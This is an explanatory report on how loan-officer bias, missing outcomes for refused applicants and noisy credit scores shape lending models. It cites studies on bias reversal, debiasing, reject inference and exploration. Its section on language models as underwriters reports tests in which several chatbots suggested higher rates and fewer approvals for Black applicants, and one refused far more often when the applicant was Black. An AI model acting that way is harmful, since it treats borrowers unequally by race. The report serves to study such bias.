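In the example, m is 90%, u is either +5 or −5 points, c is 80% and t is 10 points. The officer approves everyone in A, so their average u is zero and the model predicts 90%. In B he approves only people with a u of +5, so the model predicts 95%. The predictions are the same for any t above 5 and up to 15 points. Above 15 he approves nobody from B, and the theorem no longer applies because the model has no loans from B to learn from.

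Training on approval labels has the opposite effect, because a higher t means fewer approvals and so lowers predicted approval. Counting refused applicants as non-payers has the same effect as using approval labels, because with each extra refusal, someone who would have repaid can be recorded as a non-payer. Rambachan and Roth call this bias inheritance.

Under the bias reversal theorem, group B scores higher when the model is trained on loans approved by a more biased officer than when it is trained on loans approved by a less biased one. This doesn't imply that B will score higher than group A, or that either score is fair. The more biased the officer, the more the model overestimates B, so its predictions become less accurate. Bias reversal can also hurt a group that officers favour. If the officer had approved all of B and only the safer half of A, the model would have scored A at 95%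 and B at 90%. A lender that once relaxed its approval standard to help a group could therefore get a model that scores that group lower.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorem on police stops, not loans, using records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that led to a search, and withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the final model. They then discarded the results of some searches to simulate police with different levels of bias against African Americans.

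As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on what searches found placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population. Models trained on the decision to search, or on data that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the result holds with real data and an ordinary statistical model, but the researchers built the bias to fit the theorem, so real officers may not be biased in that way. Police bias also produces more records about the disfavoured group, whereas a loan officer's bias produces fewer, and the theorem ignores errors from small samples.

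### Conditions for the reversal

The bias reverses because of selective labels, meaning that the lender sees repayment only for approved applicants. If the lender could also find out how refused applicants would have repaid, it would score both groups at 90% whatever the officer had done, and his bias would disappear from the model instead of reversing.

Reversal also depends on the officer using traits that the file leaves out. Suppose he cannot tell the two halves of group B apart and estimates everyone's chance at 90%. He then approves all of them or none, so the model learns either the correct figure or nothing. If he refuses half of group B at random, the 500 people he approves still repay 90% of the time, and the model again scores the group correctly, though with fewer loans to learn from. Reversal should therefore be weaker where officers work mostly from the same data as the model.

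The theorem assumes taste-based discrimination, defined broadly as any bias that acts like a higher bar for one group. This covers both dislike of the group and a mistaken belief that everyone in it is riskier by the same amount. The result also holds if the officer's judgment includes some random error.

It may not hold if an officer judges one group less accurately than the other. Suppose he approves half of each group. In group A he correctly picks the safer half, but in group B 30% of the people he approves come from the riskier half. His borrowers from A repay 95% of the time and those from B 92%, so a repayment model scores B three points lower even though the groups are equally creditworthy. An officer could cause this without hostility, for instance because he knows less about the businesses that people in B run. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that such unequal accuracy, or stereotyping,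 could lead to different conclusions from theirs.

The remaining condition is that the lender measures repayment without bias. If staff record defaults more readily against group B, its 95% repayment rate could be recorded as 88%, and the model would rank it below group A.

Nobody knows how often all these conditions hold in lending. The theorem proves that a model doesn't have to inherit the bias of the officers who produced its data, but not that lending models usually reverse that bias.

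### Models that leave out race

The main theorem allows the model to use race, which American lenders generally leave out. In the example, the two groups have identical files, so a model without the group variable must give everyone the same score. A model trained on past approvals gives everyone 75%, so the officer's bias against B lowers A's scores as much as B's.

Real files contain information related to race. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live on the east side of town, and that where people live has no effect on whether they repay. A model that uses the neighbourhood but not the group learns that the officer approved 60% of applicants from the east and 90% from the west. The next table shows the average score for each group.

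| What the model predicts | Uses group: A, B | Uses neighbourhood only: A, B | Uses neither: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the officer | 100%, 50% | 84%, 66% | 75%, 75% |
| Repayment, with refused applicants counted as non-payers | 90%, 47.5% | 76%, 61% | 69%, 69% |
| Repayment among approved loans | 90%, 95% | 91%, 93% | 92%, 92% |

The approval model picks up part of the officer's bias through the applicant's neighbourhood, and the repayment model picks up part of the reversal in the same way. Rambachan and Roth show that this reversal can even change direction when the file reveals race imperfectly. A more biased officer might reject mainly those members of group B whose files look like most files in group A. The remaining borrowers with such files then have a better repayment record, which helps group A most because most of its members have similar files.

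### Removing bias from a model of approvals

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, measured how much bias a model of approvals can learn from real mortgage files. He took lenders' decisions on 2,067,993 American applications from 2018 for 30-year loans to buy a home. Lenders had refused 9.5% of the Hispanic or Latino applicants. He switched randomly chosen approvals in that group to refusals until the refusal rate doubled, and left everyone else's decisions alone. He therefore knew how much bias he had added and could check results against the original decisions.

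He trained a widely used machine-learning model, XGBoost, to predict the biased decisions from credit score, debts, income, county, property type and similar variables. He compared four ways of keeping the added bias out:

- **Exclusion.** The model never receives the applicant's ethnicity.
- **Penalty.** The training process rewards accuracy but also penalises any association between predictions and ethnicity. The modeller has to decide how much weight to give the penalty.
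- **Averaging.** The model uses ethnicity in training. To score an applicant, it makes a prediction for each ethnicity and averages them, weighted by the groups' shares of all applicants.
- **Most favourable prediction.** This works like averaging, but the applicant gets the better of the two predictions.

Each of the four methods gives two people with the same file the same result. Tenev set each model's cutoff so that it refused about 7.2% of all applicants, the overall refusal rate in the biased data. Even a perfect method would therefore refuse slightly more people than the lenders originally did.

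| Decisions | Hispanic or Latino applicants refused | Other applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original lenders | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| With bias added | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Exclusion | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Averaging | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Most favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% |

Leaving ethnicity out removed very little of the bias because the model could reproduce it from other variables closely related to ethnicity.

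The penalty produced the smallest gap, but partly by making the model worse at predicting the original decisions. Tenev measured how well each model ranked applications against those decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The penalised model scored 0.704 and the other three about 0.785. The penalised model was the worst at identifying people the original lenders had refused, and it refused more of the non-Hispanic applicants they had approved. Averaging and using the most favourable prediction removed more than half of the added gap without this loss of performance.

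The ranking of the methods changed when Tenev instead switched approvals to refusals in the neighbourhoods with the highest proportions of Hispanic or Latino residents, whatever the applicant's own ethnicity. Choosing the most favourable prediction now left about two-thirds of the added refusals of Hispanic or Latino applicants in place, because applicants of every ethnicity there had a poor approval record. Averaging worked much better, but only because he averaged over counties as well as ethnicities. A lender could do the same only if it suspected that location was the problem, and it would lose any legitimate information the county contains.

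These methods also can't reveal mistakes that a loan officer made with both groups, such as refusing good applicants who were self-employed. In the two-group example, averaging would score everyone at 75%, and using the most favourable prediction would score everyone at 100%, which is how the officer treated group A. Tenev likewise treats the lenders' original decisions as the standard to recover, though he doesn't claim that they were fair.

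His random refusals would hardly have affected a repayment model, because refusing people at random doesn't change how the others repay. Refusals by neighbourhood could do more damage, since they might leave the lender with almost no loans in some areas. Training on repayment instead of approvals can therefore achieve more than correcting an approval model afterwards, provided that the repayment data are sound. It also avoids the question of whether the law allows lenders to use ethnicity to build the model, as three of the methods do. Tenev takes no position on that question.

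### Language models as underwriters

Developers train large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, rather than to predict loan approvals or repayment. They then adjust the models, partly with human feedback on their answers. If a lender asks one of these models to assess a mortgage application, the answer depends on patterns in the text and on those adjustments. The resulting loans don't change the model unless someone retrains it on them.

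Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested how large language models respond to race in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They made six copies of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Further experiments replaced the stated race with a name or a city, or told the model to "use no bias".

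| How the application indicated race | Approval gap for Black applicants | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name associated with Black or white people | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with a large or small Black population | Not significant | 0.06 points higher |
| Stated race, with the instruction to use no bias | None | 0.14 points higher |

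The gaps were widest for applicants with low credit scores. At a score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 13.3 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants. It also suggested an interest rate almost half a percentage point higher, which would add about $35,700 in interest over the life of a $334,000 mortgage. All eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most recommended fewer approvals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer when the applicant was Black, but almost never when the applicant was white.

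The rows for names and cities matter most for lending because a lender would not normally tell a model the applicant's race. The gaps in those rows are much smaller, and a name or city may also suggest things other than race, such as wealth.

Bowen and colleagues also compared the suggested rates with repayment on 1,000 other loans for which they had real credit scores and payment records. Without any information about race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested higher rates for borrowers who later fell behind, and its rates predicted this better than the lenders' own rates did. Most of this predictive power came from the credit score. After the researchers adjusted for risk, the model's rates for Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly. When they disclosed each borrower's race, a significant gap appeared that risk did not explain, although Black and white borrowers had fallen behind about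 equally often.

They conclude that the extra charge probably wouldn't maximise profit. The evidence is limited, because 1,000 loans is a small sample for comparing missed payments, and a human lender had already approved every loan. If those lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black borrowers in the sample would repay better than Black applicants in general, just as group B does in the example.

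Other tests suggest that bias in language models varies with the model and the prompt. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five publicly downloadable models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the prompt contained only race and a credit score, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, suggested interest rates 0.59 percentage points higher for Black applicants, while Command R suggested rates 0.97 points lower. When the prompt also included income, debts and other details, all five models suggested rates 0.05 to 0.32 points higher for Black applicants.

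The role assigned in the prompt also mattered. Given only race and a credit score, a model called Mistral charged Black applicants 0.31 points more when told it was a white loan officer and 0.37 points less when told it was a Black one. A bank that rewords its instructions could therefore unintentionally change how it treats a group.

The more recent *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no racial gap in decisions. It used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.1% of the Black-named applications and 27.3% of the white-named ones. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. Two other models also showed no gap, including Llama 3.1 8B, for which Cook and Kazinnik had found a gap in interest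 rates. Cook and Kazinnik indicated race differently and asked the model for a different decision, so both results can be right.

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, also examined the numbers that Gemma computes on the way to an answer. They calculated the average difference in these numbers between Black-named and white-named applications. When they added a large multiple of this difference to the numbers for 32 approved white-named applications, the model refused almost all of them. Making the reverse change to Black-named applications that the model had refused produced few approvals. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

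The experiment shows that Gemma still contains racial information that can affect its decisions. It doesn't show that Gemma discriminates in ordinary use, because no lender would alter a model in this way. The researchers also found that changing the instructions without mentioning race, or retraining the model slightly, could produce a racial gap in approvals, so a lender that modifies a language model after testing it cannot rely on the earlier test.

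Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment earlier in the process. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes an audit of systems in which several language models share a decision. The audit checks whether some applicants receive lower scores or closer scrutiny before the final decision, as well as whether they get the loan. The researchers developed the audit for hiring and found similar patterns in simulated credit decisions.

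All of these experiments are simulations, and lenders do not normally let a general-purpose language model decide on loans. Tripathy and Buckmann note that such models usually predict default less well than established credit models when the data are already in tables. They are more useful to lenders for reading documents, though they still made many mistakes at this in mid-2026. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage tasks such as matching payroll deposits to an employer's records. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right answer about 77% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 51%.

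A lender can combine the two technologies by having a language model extract facts from documents and a separate model, trained on repayment, estimate the risk. Premise 2 could then hold for the decision itself. The lender could also use repayment data to correct some errors in the extracted facts, for example if the language model regularly understated one group's income and that group repaid better than predicted. But it would have repayment data only for the applicants it approved.

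## Missing outcomes and thin credit records

A lender can learn from repayment only if it has lent to enough people in the disadvantaged group (premise 3). Past refusals make this learning harder because the lender never saw how the refused applicants would have repaid, and because those applicants had fewer loans with which to build a credit record.

### Models that work only on approved loans

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. Group A includes 200 self-employed applicants, group B includes 600, and everyone else has a salary. Loan officers approved everyone with a salary, and 5% of those borrowers defaulted. They approved only a tenth of the self-employed, choosing people whose accounts they knew to be sound, and 5% of those borrowers also defaulted. Of the other self-employed applicants, 15% would have defaulted, but they got no loans, so the lender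 could not observe this rate.

A model trained on the approved loans, but without what the officers knew about the accounts, predicts a 5% risk for everyone. If the lender checks the model against approved loans, it will find a default rate of 5% in both groups, as predicted. But among all applicants, the true risk is 6.8% in group A and 10.4% in group B. The model understates the risk of both groups, and its error is three times as large for B.

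This error favours group B, as in bias reversal, but the opposite error is just as hard to see. Suppose the officers had approved self-employed applicants only if they were relatives of existing customers, and that these borrowers defaulted 15% of the time, while those refused would have defaulted 5% of the time. The model would predict 15% for everyone who is self-employed, which again matches the approved loans perfectly. A lender with a 10% cutoff would then refuse all 800 self-employed applicants, 600 of them from group B, although nine in ten have a risk of only 5%.

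To measure such errors, researchers need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, simulated those outcomes. They started with 7,414 real personal loan applications from new customers to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. People from the most disadvantaged quarter of regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans.

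The researchers used a fifth of the applications to estimate how the chances of funding and of default depended on the information in the file. They used these estimates to simulate a funding decision and a repayment outcome for each applicant. They then hid the outcomes of applicants who were not funded in the simulation, trained several models on the remaining data, and tested them on all applicants.

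Models trained only on funded loans ranked applicants less accurately than models that also used estimated outcomes for the other applicants. Testing on funded loans alone made the funded-only models look more accurate than they were. It also understated the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and others for every model, however it was trained. An auditor who sees only funded loans could therefore miss part of a gap even if the lender had trained its model well.

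The simulation favours models that fill in missing outcomes because its artificial repayments depend only on the information in the file. Unfunded applicants therefore repay just as often as funded applicants with the same file, which may not be true of real people. The estimates of default also rest on very few cases, since a fifth of the sample would contain only about 13 defaults.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

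Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build or test a model. In the simplest version, a lender trains a model on approved loans, uses it to predict the outcomes of refused applicants, and adds those predictions to its data. The lender can also leave refused applicants out and give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them. In parcelling, the lender assumes that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores, by a factor it chooses.

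Apart from parcelling, these methods assume that approved and refused applicants with the same file would default equally often. In the first version of the example, the lender would predict a 5% risk for the 720 refused applicants and add them to its 1,280 approved loans. A model trained on all 2,000 records would still predict 5%. Parcelling with a factor of three would give the correct figure of 15%, but only because the lender happened to choose the right factor. In the second version, where the refused applicants were safer, the same factor would increase the error.

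Parcelling can also be unfair when officers were biased. If they held Black applicants to a stricter standard, they refused some who were no riskier than white applicants they approved. Using a single factor for both groups would probably overstate the risk of refused Black applicants relative to refused white ones.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the assumption of equal risk holds if the lender always followed a score and still has all the data that went into it, but fails if staff overrode the score because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. Records from loan officers with wide discretion are therefore a poor basis for reject inference.

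The method that Coston and colleagues used also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of a loan, but strict automation removes that chance for some applicants. If a lender refused everyone with a score below 600, it has no loans from which to learn how applicants with a score of 550 would repay.

A lender can calculate how much its conclusions would change if funded and unfunded applicants with the same file were not equally risky. Suppose half of the applicants with a certain file got a loan and 4% of those borrowers defaulted. If between 4% and 8% of the other half would have defaulted, the average risk for that file is between 4% and 6%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) developed methods for calculating such ranges and applied them to personal loans at the same Australian bank.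 The usual analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The paper then calculated how different funded and unfunded applicants would have to be for that gap to disappear. A lender still has to judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

The best test of reject inference is to lend to people without scoring them first. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 such loans from Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. They defaulted 1.7 times as often as the loans the company approved normally. The company had accepted about 69% of its other applicants. If the 1,967 borrowers were typical of everyone who applied, the refused applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones.

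Kozodoi and colleagues also had microloans that a lender had approved at random. Their method of guessing outcomes for only some of the refused applicants outperformed the alternatives, but they concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve credit scores. A better way of testing models, which combines approved loans with prior knowledge about how many refused applicants would default, improved results more. Using it to decide what share of applicants to approve raised profit by about 8%. These results concern accuracy and profit, and don't show whether reject inference narrows or widens gaps between groups.

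### Why noise hurts good applicants

Even if a lender knew how everyone in its past data would have repaid, it might know too little about a new applicant. A person with a thin file has few past payments to use in predicting future ones. Their score will therefore contain more noise, or random error, which may make them look more or less likely to repay than they are.

A sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants:

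estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of true creditworthiness in the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. It is 1 if the score has no noise and approaches 0 as the noise grows.

Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, with an average of 640 and a standard deviation of 50 points on a scale like a credit score's. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 25 points in the group with long records and 55 in the group with thin files. The lender therefore gives the score a weight of 80% in the first group and about 45% in the second. The table shows the lender's average estimate for people at three levels of true creditworthiness.

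| True creditworthiness | Estimate with a long record | Estimate with a thin file |
|---|---|---|
| 680 | 672 | 658 |
| 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 600 | 608 | 622 |

If the lender approves everyone with an estimate of at least 660, a typical applicant at 680 will get a loan if they have a long record but not if they have a thin file. Assuming that creditworthiness and noise are normally distributed, the lender approves 33% of the group with long records and 28% of the group with thin files. This gap arises even though the estimates for the second group are not too low on average and the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone.

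Noise can also increase approvals. With a cutoff of 620, below the average, the lender would approve 67% of the group with long records and 72% of the group with thin files, because noise would hide more bad risks than good ones. Noise harms a group most when lenders refuse the majority of its applicants.

US lenders are not allowed to use the average for a racial group in this way, but they can use the average for people with thin files. A reliable borrower with little credit history will then look much like everyone else with little credit history.

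### Noise in American credit scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how much this matters for American mortgages. They linked credit reports on 50 million people to data on income, addresses and property, and inferred from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They judged refused mortgage applicants by whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying.

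Applicants' records on other loans provided new information about people who were refused a mortgage, which reject inference usually can't do. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan, and among approved applicants, trouble with other loans was closely related to trouble with the mortgage. These records are still an imperfect substitute for mortgage outcomes, because refused applicants don't have to make mortgage payments alongside their other loan payments.

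They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random borrower who repays above a random borrower who defaults. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for the rest.

The scoring formula could have caused this gap by fitting the majority better than smaller groups. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants. Training a separate model for each group or giving both groups equal weight made little difference to the gap. The variables that predicted default were much the same in each group.

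Differences in the credit records themselves explained more, about half of the gap in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a past default or without a mortgage. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past default, perhaps because disadvantaged groups have less stable incomes or because some of their missed payments never reach the credit bureaus.

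To estimate the harm done by the noise, Blattner and Nelson built a mathematical model of a mortgage lender that weighs a credit score and other information as in the formula above. They needed to know how much lenders could tell about applicants from all the available information. If lenders knew nothing, the borrowers they only just approved would default no more often than the others. The more lenders know, the larger the gap in default rates should be.

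To identify borrowers who had only just qualified, the researchers studied banks that were about to be examined under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer areas. Banks lend a little more freely before these examinations. Among the extra borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, so there was no sign that the banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard. Noisy scores could therefore create a gap in approvals even where lenders' standards were equal.

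The standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Blattner and Nelson then calculated what would happen if scores were equally precise for both groups and each group's underlying risk stayed the same.

| | Minority applicants | Low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate at present | about 35% | about 35% |
| Approval rate of the comparison group | over 50% | over 50% |
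| Reduction in the gap with equally precise scores | 8 points | 0.8 points |

For minority applicants, equal precision would close about half of the gap in approvals. Nearly half of the extra approvals would go to good risks whom lenders now refuse by mistake. Low-income applicants would gain far less, partly because better information would also expose bad risks whom lenders now approve by mistake. The low-income estimates are less reliable, because bank examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

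In a second calculation, the lender had only the credit score, without details such as the size of the down payment or what its staff had learned about the applicant. The gap in mistaken refusals between disadvantaged and other applicants widened. An automated lender that relied on the score alone could therefore do worse than the lenders it replaced, even if it had none of their biases.

These calculations assume that lenders compete perfectly and that risk and noise are normally distributed. They leave out interest rates, and they rely on refinancings to estimate the risk of borrowers who barely qualified. They also show the value of equal precision but not how to achieve it.

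### Do past refusals explain poor records?

Blattner and Nelson warn that noisy credit scores could stay noisy. If lenders refuse people because their records contain too little information, those people will have added little to their records by the next time they apply. An officer's bias could therefore keep affecting applicants after the officer has left, even when they apply to other lenders.

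More recent evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. By age 30, 91% of people had a credit file, with little difference by race or parental income. Black 30-year-olds averaged 10 accounts on their reports, and white 30-year-olds averaged 11.

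Even so, the average score in 2020 was 621 for Black Americans and 719 for white Americans, and gaps of this size had already appeared by age 25. Missed payments were the main cause. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on a bill or loan in the previous four years. The late payments were most often on phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to debt collectors, and much less often on credit cards, car loans or mortgages.

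Loan officers play no part in phone bills, so past refusals of credit can't directly cause most of these entries. They could contribute indirectly if people without affordable credit are less able to pay a bill when money is short. But the number of accounts explains little of the racial gap in average credit scores among young adults.

This doesn't contradict Blattner and Nelson's main result, which is about how accurately a score ranks people within a group. A past default lowers a person's score and also makes it less accurate. The AUC was 0.72 for people with a serious past default and 0.82 for people with none. Many of the people lenders find hard to judge therefore have damaged credit records rather than thin ones.

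### Better models for poor records

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, disagree with Blattner and Nelson's conclusion that better prediction technology couldn't fix the problem. They had quarterly credit records for a million American households from 2004 to 2015, and used 79 variables from them to build a machine-learning model. Like ordinary credit scores, the model predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They trained it on one quarter's records and tested it on records from two years later.

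| Borrowers | AUC of the credit score | AUC of the machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Higher incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The model was more accurate than the credit score for everyone, and the improvement was largest for the groups that the score had ranked least accurately. The AUC gap between minority borrowers and others fell from 0.062 to 0.029. The credit score was much less accurate for people with thin files, missed payments or no mortgage, whereas the model was almost as accurate for them as for other people. This may be partly because the model gave less weight to the length of a person's credit history and more to the amount owed.

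Blattner and Nelson tested whether tailoring a model to each group would narrow the gap, using models that were about as accurate as the commercial score to begin with. Albanesi and Vamossy tested whether a much more accurate model would narrow it. They also studied everyone with a credit record, whereas Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants. It's possible both that existing scores waste information in poor records and that those records contain less information than good ones.

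Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a borrower a better score. Albanesi and Vamossy compared where each person ranked under the model and under the credit score. Under the model, people in the lowest fifth of incomes rose by about 4.5 percentiles relative to others, and people under 30 by about 2.3. People in areas with a Black and Hispanic majority rose by 1 percentile. But in a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose actual race was known, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about 1 percentile relative to others. The paper suggests that the credit score had given those borrowers extra points for having a mortgage.

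The test also covers only debts that people already had. It can show how well a model predicts which existing borrowers will fall behind, but not how someone who has never had a loan would handle a first one.

### Rent, bills and bank accounts

Lenders can also look beyond the usual credit record by asking for proof of rent and utility payments, or for access to a bank account's cash-flow data, which show money coming in and going out. Such data could help people who have no score, but that group may be small. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, the companies behind VantageScore 4.0 claim that it covers 94% of American adults. The larger potential benefit is a more accurate score for people who already have one.

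The evidence for that benefit is mixed. Blattner and Nelson's second calculation supports it, because information beyond the credit score reduced the gap in mistaken refusals. But when they added records of payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus often lack, the gap in accuracy between groups did not shrink. People who miss payments on payday loans often miss payments on ordinary loans too, so the new records may have repeated information in the old ones.

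The findings of Bakker and colleagues suggest that adding rent and bill data to credit files would help some people and hurt others. The files already contain many unpaid phone and energy bills. Adding bills paid on time would help lenders recognise reliable payers with few loans. Adding more missed payments would lower other people's scores, and because missed bills are more common among Black young adults, their average score could fall even as their scores became more accurate. The same study found that Black borrowers were more likely to fall behind than white borrowers with the same score, which makes a large rise in the group's average less likely.

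Cash-flow data would show a lender the applicant's income, which credit files leave out. Bakker and colleagues found that people with higher incomes missed fewer payments, but that differences in income explained only about 15% of the gap in missed payments between Black and white Americans. Income and wealth together explained at most about a third of the gaps they studied. Income could still help a lender distinguish reliable from unreliable borrowers within each group, and bank accounts contain details that annual tax records lack, such as whether the balance runs out before payday. The study did not test a credit score built on bank or rent data, so its evidence about such scores is indirect.

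New data, such as rent records, also don't supply the missing outcomes. To learn how well regular rent payments predict loan repayment, a lender needs repayment records for people who paid their rent regularly. If it has always refused renters with thin credit files, it has no such records for them and can get them only by lending to some of them. Blattner told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that some fintech companies already do this.

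## When learning from new loans corrects an early error

A lender approves some applicants, records who repays, retrains its model on the results and uses the new version to assess the next applicants. Premise 4 is that lenders keep repeating this cycle for the disadvantaged group, so that the repayment data gradually removes any bias the model started with.

The model's decisions determine which results the lender sees. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* that a lender can correct a model that is too optimistic about some applicants, because it approves them and sees them default. If the model is too pessimistic, the lender refuses them and never gets the evidence that it was wrong.

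### How an estimate freezes

Suppose the lender again makes one-year loans of $1,000 at 11.1% interest, so it breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay. In group B, 92% would repay, so lending to them would earn about $22 per loan. But the lender has made only 100 loans to the group so far, and 88 of those borrowers repaid.

Chance alone can produce this result. If the true rate is 92%, about 18% of samples of 100 loans will have a rate below 90%, compared with about 1% of samples of 1,000 loans. A group that officers mostly refused in the past has fewer loans on record, so its starting estimate is more likely to be misleading.

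The lender now expects to lose $22 on each loan to group B, so it refuses everyone in the group. Retraining the model never corrects the estimate, because each new version uses the same 100 loans and gives the same 88%. If 10,000 people from group B apply each month, the lender gives up about $222,000 a month in profit, and 9,200 people who would have repaid go without a loan.

Suppose the true rate is 88% but the estimate from the first 100 loans is 92%. The lender approves everyone, and another 100 or so completed loans are typically enough to bring the combined estimate down to 90%. This correction is reliable but can be expensive. If the lender has to wait a year for results, it will have made 120,000 loans in that time, at a loss of about $2.7 million. It would see the problem sooner if it tracked missed monthly payments.

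A lender that raises the interest rate instead of refusing the loan keeps getting data. If it thinks 88% of group B will repay, it can charge 13.6% interest, see that 92% of the borrowers repay, and lower the interest rate. But the higher interest rate can also cause some of the defaults the lender predicted, which is the self-fulfilling expectation that Arrow described. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this becomes a feedback loop when the lender retrains its model on the outcomes.

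Lenders rarely refuse a whole group, and in Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage data they approved most Black applicants. Estimates are more likely to stop being updated for smaller sets of applicants, such as people with thin files and irregular incomes, who may come disproportionately from one group.

Whether loans to some members of a group help those who were refused depends on the model. Suppose it rates everyone in group B four points too low. It estimates 93% for applicants whose true repayment rate is 97% and approves them, but it estimates 88% for those whose true rate is 92% and refuses them. When 97% of the approved applicants repay, a model with a single adjustment for the whole group will raise its estimate for everyone in B, and applicants with a true rate of 92% will start to qualify. A model that estimates the two sets of applicants separately will correct only its estimate for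 those it approved.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, studied a similar problem in hiring. In their mathematical model, unprejudiced firms take turns hiring the candidate they predict is most skilled, based on the records of everyone hired before. The two groups are equally skilled, but a few unlucky hires may lead firms to underestimate the minority at first.

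The error fades if each firm sees one candidate from each group. Candidates vary, so the majority candidate is sometimes weak, and the firm then hires the minority candidate, which improves the records. But if each firm sees one minority candidate and many majority candidates, at least one majority candidate nearly always looks better, and there is a substantial chance that no firm ever hires from the minority again. For 1,000 hires, the proof requires only about ten majority candidates per job.

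The second result applies less directly to lending, because a lender can approve everyone above its cutoff rather than having to pick one winner. It matters more for a lender that is short of money and funds only its best applicants.

### What it costs to find out

A lender can unfreeze an estimate by exploration, which means approving some applicants whom the model would refuse, in order to learn whether they repay. The simplest method is a lottery. If the lender approves a random 2% of group B's 10,000 monthly applicants, it makes 200 loans a month. To estimate a repayment rate of 92% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 700 loans:

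number of loans = 1.96² × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 707

That takes three and a half months, and the last loans finish a year later, so the lender has its answer about 16 months after it starts. Reject inference would be quicker, but it would rely on guesses instead of the real outcomes a lottery provides. The lottery does not use the model's predictions, so the model's errors cannot affect who enters the sample.

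| True repayment rate in group B | Lender's result on 700 loans | Borrowers who default | What the lender does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Gains $15,600 | 56 | Approves the group and earns $222,000 a month |
| 88% | Loses $15,600 | 84 | Goes on refusing the group |

The experiment is worth running even if the lender thinks it will probably lose money. Suppose the lender at first considered repayment rates of 88% and 92% equally likely. After seeing 88 of 100 borrowers repay, it should put the chance that the true rate is 92% at about 28%. A chance of just over 6% would be enough to justify the experiment, even counting only the first month of profit that would follow. A lender that refuses everyone because its best estimate is 88% ignores the chance that the rate is higher.

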